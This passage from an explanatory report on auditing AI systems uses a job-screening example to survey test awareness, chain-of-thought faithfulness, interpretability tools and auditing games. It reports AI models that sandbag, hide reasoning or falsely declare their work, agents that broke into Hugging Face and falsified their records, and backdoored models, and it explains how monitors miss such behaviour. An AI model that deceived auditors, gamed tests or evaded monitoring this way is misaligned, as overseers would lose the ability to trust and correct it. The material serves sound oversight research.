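An unchanged system can also behave differently in an audit if the model recognizes that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts from tests apart from 333 transcripts from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than their predecessors. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark, which used different transcripts, where the best overall score among nine models was 0.83.

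These scores measure what models can recognize when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they act on it. The scores are also reliable only if the models answer honestly.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. The rate depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite a rate of up to a third for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), head of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, gives 1 to 2 percent for the same model. Both figures could underestimate awareness, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

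Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested affects models' behavior. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. A clean result may therefore be partly due to the model recognizing the test. Li and colleagues note the opposite possibility, that a model might behave badly in a test because it realizes that its actions have no real consequences.

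The rule of three shows how much a clean result could lose. Suppose the auditor runs *n* tests without finding a failure, but the model recognized a share *a* of them and behaved well for that reason. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about ordinary use, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate becomes

3 / (n(1 − a))

With 3,000 tests and no recognition, the bound is 0.1 percent. It rises to 0.5 percent if *a* is 80 percent, and to 10 percent if *a* is 99 percent. If the model recognizes every test, a clean result sets no limit. The auditor usually doesn't know *a* and can't infer it from a benchmark score, because a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. Li and colleagues recommend reporting evaluation awareness alongside safety results, which would at least warn readers when a test is easy to recognize.

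Records of past use are less vulnerable to this problem. The screener scored last year's 200,000 applications in ordinary use, so an auditor can examine those scores without having to disguise a test. But records can't show how the model would behave in situations that haven't arisen, so the auditor still needs realistic tests for those.

Tests are hard to make realistic, even when they use real conversations. In a study by Li and colleagues, models rated how test-like conversations seemed, and about 11 percent of the variation in their ratings was explained by which model had written the replies. Replacing up to nine of the final messages with newly generated ones didn't remove this effect.

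### What different remedies prove

Auditors can look for evidence outside the company's control or ask the company for technical proof of what it is running, and the two methods prove different things.

| Remedy | What it can prove | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced queries | What the live system returned for those queries | The company can't distinguish the auditor from an ordinary user |
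| Data donated by users | What those users received | The records are genuine; for wider conclusions, the donors resemble other users |
| Cryptographic commitment | That a file is identical to the one the company committed to earlier | Nobody can make a different file with the same fingerprint |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed weights produced a particular answer | The proof method is sound, and the software implements it correctly |
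| Hardware attestation | That a particular machine loaded particular software | The chip and its maker are trustworthy, and users' requests go to that machine |

Of the remedies here, only unannounced queries and donated data don't need the company's cooperation. In the hiring case, the auditor could submit test applications through the public website or ask real applicants to share their results. Both methods cover the whole deployed system, including its prompts and filters. But applicants may learn only that the employer rejected them, not their score. Volunteers may also differ from other applicants, so their results are better for checking the audit interface than for estimating pass rates. Test applications take up recruiters' time and might breach the website's terms, so the auditor may need legal advice first.

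In a cryptographic commitment, the company publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. If the company later gives a regulator a file with the same fingerprint, the regulator can be confident that it is the original file. However, a match doesn't prove that the company is using that file to score applications.

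With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can show that the committed weights produced a given output from a given input, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. The main obstacle is computing time. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition model far smaller than a modern language model. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a 2024 method made such proofs possible for a language model with 13 billion weights, but each one still took several minutes. Even at five minutes each, proofs for 200,000 applications would take almost two years on one machine. The employer could instead record all the scores and then prove only a sample that the auditor chooses after the recording, so that the employer can't know in advance which scores it will have to prove.

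Hardware attestation is usually much faster. A processor with a secret key from its manufacturer measures the software that a machine has loaded and signs the result. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved version. The measurement can cover the system prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights, if the company includes them. But it doesn't show whether the employer sends applications to that machine or to another one. The employer could have the approved machine sign each score so that an applicant or auditor can check where it came from.

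None of these technical proofs shows that the weights are safe. If Screener B's weights contained the rowing-club rule when it was audited, a valid proof for every later application would confirm only that the employer was still using the model with that rule. The proofs don't solve the problem of evaluation awareness either, because the same weights can behave differently in a test and in ordinary use.

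## Reading the model's written reasoning

A score of 62 doesn't show why the screener gave it. If the screener writes a chain of thought before scoring, the auditor can look there for reasons, and might find a remark about a career break that wouldn't appear in a table of pass rates. Other AI systems work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software. An agent's transcript records its actions and their results, often along with its reasoning, so the auditor can compare what the agent wrote with what it did.

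The auditor first has to establish which text the company has supplied. Raw reasoning is everything the model wrote before its answer, but most users see only a summary. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study of 30 models by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, notes that the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested provide only summaries. A summary may leave out a sentence the auditor needs. The employer in the hiring case may have only summaries, so the auditor would have to ask the developer for the raw text.

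### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually look for behavior that the written steps can't explain.

In a hint test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question and then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favors option A. If the answer changes to A, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning admits it:

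disclosure rate = changed answers that admit the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted option

If 200 answers change to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions using the hint in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25 percent. Some answers would have changed without the hint, so researchers also estimate how many changes were due to chance.

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed 25 percent of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39 percent. Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found disclosure rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. An auditor who reads only the explanation next to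 a score could therefore miss most of what the model wrote about its reasons.

The Redwood study covers newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Anthropic had written that its recent models used hints too rarely for such tests to work, but all the Claude models in the study followed some. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most other models and rarely disclosed them. Their low disclosure rate may partly reflect what the summaries of their reasoning left out.

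All 30 models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. In some cases, a model that did not disclose a correct hint was probably not concealing anything, because it may have solved the problem on its second attempt without using the hint. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the median difference fell to 19 points.

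Disclosure rates also depend on which model judges the reasoning. The Redwood study could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than in their results, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated its reasoning as far more faithful. When an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same transcripts, the rate was close to the original. Neither judge had verified labels, so the 39 percent figure is best treated as one judge's estimate.

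An auditor can also test faithfulness without planting anything, for example by asking the screener's model whether applicant A is better qualified than applicant B, and then whether B is better qualified than A. If the model answers yes both times with different justifications, at least one justification is a poor guide to how it chooses.

### Clues in documents

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a screener gets its information from applicants' files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied this difference with 15 downloadable models. They gave each model evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether it tailored its answer to those preferences. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and the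 preference was either stated outright or left for the model to infer from items such as emails.

They then calculated how often a model tailored its answer without recording that decision in its reasoning:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60 percent of those record the decision, silent tailoring affects 20 percent of all answers. In the experiments, the rate of silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool. All 15 models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

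An AI screener that opens résumés with a tool and infers applicants' sex from them would meet both conditions. The rates may differ for such a screener, because penalizing an applicant is different from adapting to a user's politics. If the employer's software pastes the résumé into the prompt instead, the result about tools may not apply.

Gema and colleagues told the models to explain how each source had shaped the answer, but this didn't reliably solve the problem. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models silently tailored their answers to user messages more than before.

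The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. With the reasoning included, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Reading the reasoning in addition to the context and the answer raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in user messages, and had no detectable benefit when the evidence came from tools. For a weaker monitor, reading the reasoning raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition.

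### Why hard tasks may leave better evidence

Using a hint takes very little thought, so a model can do it without writing anything down. But a language model usually does a limited amount of computation for each token, so for a long calculation or a complicated plan it may have to write down intermediate results to use later. If a model can't plan a deception without writing, the plan should appear in its raw reasoning.

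A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. In 13 evaluations, OpenAI found that monitoring reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that caught many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

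But a task that one model can do only by writing out its reasoning may be easy enough for the next model to do without writing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on a measure of control over its own reasoning text, up from 16.1 percent for Sol.

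OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes OpenAI's confidence about hidden messages. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### How training can change the text

If a developer rewarded a model for passing tests and penalized it whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, the model would earn the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. This training could remove mentions of cheating from the reasoning without reducing the cheating.

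A model's written reasoning can become less informative even when nobody trains on it directly. Young reports that, in a study by Chen and colleagues, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

A developer may also train on reasoning by accident. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its reward code had access to the chain of thought in roughly 8 percent of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was unsure how much this had affected the model. An auditor who plans to rely on a model's reasoning should therefore ask for training records that show whether any reward depended on that reasoning.

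akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* retells a case from the same system card. The model used macros in a task where it was not supposed to, then added a line of code falsely declaring that it had used none. Its written reasoning mentioned no deception, but a tool that translates activations into words produced the phrase "trick to obscure intent". That translation could be wrong, but the false declaration was visible in the code.

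### What damning and clean passages show

Suppose the screener's reasoning includes the sentence "she may soon take maternity leave", followed by a low score. This is strong evidence that the model considered the applicant's sex, but weaker evidence that sex lowered the score, because its reasoning can mention a factor that doesn't affect the score. Masking whatever prompted the remark and rescoring the application would help settle this, but only for that application.

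A clean transcript proves much less, and its value depends on the disclosure rate. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that sex affected a particular score, and that the model would admit this 25 percent of the time. If the transcript doesn't mention sex, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

With a disclosure rate of 90 percent, it would fall to 1.1 percent. The auditor can estimate the screener's own disclosure rate by planting clues in test résumés and counting how often the reasoning mentions the ones that change the score.

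Reading more transcripts helps if each has an independent chance of revealing the problem. If sex affected 16 scores and the model had a 25 percent chance of admitting it each time, the chance that none of the 16 transcripts contained an admission would be only 1 percent. But Gema and colleagues' results suggest that omissions follow patterns. If the model never mentions clues it infers from résumés, 200,000 transcripts without an admission would be no more reassuring than 16.

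### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), shows what the agents' raw reasoning can add to a record of their actions.

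The agents were being evaluated and were not a released product. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without permission. They used AI reviewers to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give several reasons.

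| Reason in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

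The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Someone who saw only the break-in could easily have assumed that the agents mainly wanted to steal answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and their reasoning showed that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by other means, but OpenAI ran no such check.

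The agents often recognized that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. These passages are persuasive because they fit the agents' actions and similar reasoning appears in many transcripts. But the investigators could not query the main model, so they could not correct the mistaken belief and see whether the same agents would still attack.

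#### The conditions of the investigation

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including ones about the agents' reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigation covered events only up to July 13, although OpenAI has reported that agents compromised more of its own systems after that date. OpenAI's 37-page report covers a longer period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the investigators' remit did not include checking that account.

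OpenAI could redact any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. It allowed the investigators to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. In an online discussion of the report, some readers praised the work but objected that these terms were too restrictive for an independent investigation.

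#### Reviewing transcripts at scale

The first difficulty was getting the right transcripts. OpenAI supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to their authors and found that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI later estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of that activity, and supplied a much larger set. The investigators then checked 100 random messages against the larger set. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the likely author of another six. With one author in 100 missing, up to about 5 percent of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set.

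Agents had also falsified part of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler tampering. An auditor should therefore compare transcripts with logs that the agents can't alter.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to analyze them. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. One AI reviewer described an agent's deceptive change to a Hugging Face project without making the deception clear. A second reviewer suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

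The wording of a search also affected the results. A narrow definition of interest in tampering with transcripts fit at least 20 percent of agents, while some broader definitions fit about 50 percent. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. As with any AI judge, people should check random samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts. AI reviewers from a different developer would be less likely to share the audited model's blind spots or cooperate with it.

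### Checking the screener's reasons

For the job screener, the auditor can compare the stated reasons with the results of paired tests. Suppose the auditor submits the women's and men's chess team versions of a résumé 100 times each, and "limited leadership experience" appears in the reasoning 30 times for the women's version and 12 times for the men's. Both versions list the same leadership experience, so it can't explain the 18-point difference (margin of error about 11 points). The applicant's apparent sex probably affected how the model judged that experience, even if the reasoning never mentions sex.

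Auditors can also use masking to test a stated reason. If the screener's stated reason for deducting points is a career break, but masking the break leaves the average score unchanged, the break probably didn't cause the deduction.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, propose a check for hidden rules like the rowing-club rule in Screener B. They ask a text classifier for a label and a short reason, then measure how poorly the input supports that reason:

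drift = 1 − the larger of two similarity scores

One score is the share of the reason's main words that appear in the input, and the other measures the reason's similarity to the closest clause. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, the drift is 0.7. The method flags a decision when its drift is unusually high compared with that of trustworthy examples with the same label.

In tests with two small language models and five datasets, this method worked better than every method Liu and Zou compared it with. It was less reliable when an attacker had also trained the model to give plausible reasons, and a more elaborate version only partly solved that problem. The method might catch Screener B if the screener's reasoning attributed the extra 40 points to experience the applicant didn't have. If the applicant had real strengths, the reasoning could cite those instead, and the method would probably find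 nothing wrong.

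## Inspecting activations and weights

A model's written reasoning may leave out the detail an auditor is looking for, but the model still computes its answer through its activations, which an auditor with white-box access can record. For each token the model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that people can't interpret directly. The auditor needs a tool to interpret the list, and then has to check whether the tool's interpretation is correct.

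### Probes

A probe answers one question that the auditor chooses in advance. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the screener's model can detect an applicant's sex, even though a filter removes names. The auditor takes 4,000 applications from people who stated their sex, runs them through the model without that information, and saves the activations from one layer. A simple classifier then learns from 3,000 of the applications how much weight to give each activation. For any application, it outputs

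p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. An output of 0.91 means the applicant is probably a woman, according to the probe. The auditor then tests the probe on the remaining 1,000 applications and might find that it is right 88 percent of the time.

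If a probe can predict applicants' sex from the model's activations, the activations carry information related to sex. The probe might be detecting career breaks instead, if women in the sample have more of them, so the auditor should also test it on men with career breaks and women without. Even if the probe does detect sex, that doesn't show that the model uses the information when it scores an applicant.

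To test that, the auditor can remove what the probe reads and score the applications again. If *ŵ* is *w* scaled to length one, the altered activations are

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Suppose that removing the probe's direction from the activations raises women's pass rate from 27 to 29 percent and leaves men's at 30. If removing randomly chosen directions has no such effect, this is good evidence that the model was using something the probe had picked up. If the pass rates don't change, the model may not be using sex, or it may hold the same information in another direction. A new probe trained on the altered activations can show whether any of that information is left.

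How well a probe works depends on the examples it was trained on. It can do well on similar cases and much worse on a new kind, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors showed.

### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor who doesn't yet have a specific question can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits activations into more readable parts called features. It approximates each list of activations as a sum:

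h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction that the SAE learns during training and then keeps for every input. Each *f* is the strength of that feature at the current token, and *c* is a constant. A typical form of training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where *ĥ* is the approximation. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token.

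The features have no names at first. A person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. For the word "break" in "career break, 2019–2021", the output might look like this:

| Feature label | Strength |
|---|---|
| Gaps in employment | 8.2 |
| Parenting and childcare | 5.1 |
| Ranges of years | 3.4 |

If the résumé doesn't mention children, the second row suggests that the model has assumed the applicant took time off to raise them. But the label could be wrong. The feature might respond to any unpaid care, including care for an elderly relative, and the person who labeled it might have seen only passages about children. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labeling as the slowest stage of the process and the point at which the process becomes less reliable.

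To check the label, the auditor can write 50 new passages about childcare and 50 about other kinds of care, and see which activate the feature. Setting the feature's strength to zero and scoring the application again would show whether the feature affects the score.

SAE features can help rule out deception as the explanation for a model's behavior. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491, but rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it, which could look like a plan to deceive. The researchers traced how much different features contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the question, and it influenced the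 answer more than the tool's result did. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and then relied on it.

### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools produce a description in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced one called a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The researchers make three copies of the model they want to study. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
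2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a short description of them.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

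FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / variance of the original activations)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activations every time, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left out a substantial part of what was in the activations.

For the screener, an auditor might run the NLA on the last token before the score and get "assessment of a candidate returning to work, probably a mother; cautious tone". This description is easy to read but may be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA's output wrongly described the preceding text as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". An auditor can catch that kind of error by reading the text, but can't check "probably a mother" that way.

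Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They tested only claims about the text, so these patterns may not hold for claims about the model's thinking.

Editing the description gives stronger evidence. In the rabbit example, the NLA's output at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, and changed related words too. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activations. This steering succeeded about half the time, and the most common new rhymes were "mouse" and "house". The model therefore seems to have had such a plan, though the description captured it imperfectly.

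The verbalizer might also guess from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of the same model, each with a different secret word, read identical text, and the verbalizer described the three versions differently, so it can't have been relying on the text alone. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a tool like this can outperform a reader of the transcript only when the activations contain something the model's input doesn't, such as a secret learned in training. It also interprets some results as a sign that explanations can reflect the verbalizer's own processing instead of the audited model's.

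#### What the descriptions can reveal

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on tasks designed to resemble audits. In one, the open model Qwen3-8B had to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. Its activations apparently contained information that it couldn't report when asked. A model that screens job applicants might likewise pick up an applicant's native language from a cover letter and never mention it.

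The results were less encouraging on what caused a decision, the question that matters most in the hiring case. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and used the NLA to judge whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's behavior. An auditor who wants to know whether a career break lowered a score should therefore mask the break and run the application again.

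More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved at first, but results on two then got worse even as the reconstructions became more accurate. The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations, and those may not be the descriptions an auditor needs.

The amount of computation is another obstacle, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens to describe each token it processes. If each of the employer's 200,000 applications has 1,000 tokens and each description has 300, describing every token would produce 60 billion tokens. Averaging the activations of neighboring tokens reduces the computation, but can hide anything that appears in only a few tokens.

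An auditor may not need to train a new natural language autoencoder (NLA) for every customized model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Nobody knows for certain what is happening inside an ordinary model, so researchers test these tools on models with hidden properties that they planted themselves. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behavior in a model, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is.

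Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which rate a model's replies during training in place of human judges.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, researchers planted the objective by first training the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The documents listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, including a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal its reason for doing so. Marks and colleagues found that the model also exploited biases that this further training had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general objective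 as well as a list of habits.

Three of the four teams that investigated the model had its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining SAE features and trying to trick the model into revealing the objective. For example, an auditor can make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues explain in *AuditBench* (2026) that this may expose knowledge the model has learned to hide only when it answers as the assistant.

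The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game couldn't show which made the difference. Later experiments with AI agents as auditors suggest the data mattered a great deal. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE may have worked largely as a search engine for incriminating documents. When they gave their own agents only the early training data, which contained those documents, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately, so NLAs were almost a distraction. Agents with the complete training data did worse because they mainly searched the later stages.

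An auditor may not get the training data, or may find nothing incriminating in it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without the data found the audited model's objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3 percent with other tools. This is a real improvement, but most attempts still failed. The autoencoder's verbalizer also began as a copy of the audited model, so information about the fictitious study may have come from the verbalizer's own weights. The discovery would still be valid, but it would be weaker evidence of what the activations contained at that moment.

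### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Testing tools on one model can't show which work best in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors.

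An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets included one additional tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
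| Another model sets up conversations in which the audited model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't require activations or weights, but they need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives. White-box tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the researchers had planted a behavior through documents and used the weaker of two methods to discourage confessions. With the stronger method, white-box tools reduced the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

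One case shows how an SAE can help. Some models had a hidden hostility to AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with one of the models. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8 runs, after noticing features related to regulation and criticism of government and asking the model about AI policy. A tool that answers questions about activations in text raised this to 14, and having another model write varied openings raised it to 15.

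In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A stronger agent might do better with the same tools.

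AuditBench doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, since every model had something to find. The agent could also make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. An auditor who has to state one conclusion about a model that may be harmless has a harder job.

### False alarms

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, of which two concealed some of their abilities and three were harmless. In the first phase, the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging.

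The team had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompts. Probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But they also flagged models that weren't sandbagging, because the opposing team had given those models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

In a second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. This training also sometimes improved the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team classified two of the five models correctly, the same number it would have gotten by labeling every model as sandbagging. One team's results on five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the game shows that a tool can remove a problem without being good at detecting it.

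Liu and Yang (2026) give a more precise estimate from medicine in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They used data from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict death or disability, then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions and not knowing which had planted flaws.

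It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 80 to 99 percent). It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, or something that affected only some patients. The program could not find the reported problem at all in 15 percent of the 1,089.

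Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. The first problem it listed passed the check in 6 of those audits and couldn't be found in the model in 11. When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. A user could therefore look at the top of the list and have a program check each item on the model before acting on it.

Astra also audited two of the models with access to their weights. Its description of how they worked was hardly more accurate than before (0.951 instead of 0.947, where 1 is perfect). However, these models had only 25 inputs, so Astra could explore their behavior thoroughly with queries, which it can't do with every possible résumé. The prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, and a simple program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for them found all 24. The study doesn't show how well Astra would have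 done without knowing what to look for.

Internal evidence can also make a weak report look stronger. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 passages from policy documents. Reports written with evidence from another model's activations cited about 10 pieces of evidence each, compared with 4 for reports written with evidence from the passages alone. But reviewers found the claims in the activation-based reports less well grounded in the passages.

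Yoo then supplied internal evidence that belonged to a different passage. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was still largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. An auditor can run the same check by replacing the SAE features for one application with those from another. If the report reads much the same, the features didn't support its conclusion.

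### Planted and natural behaviors

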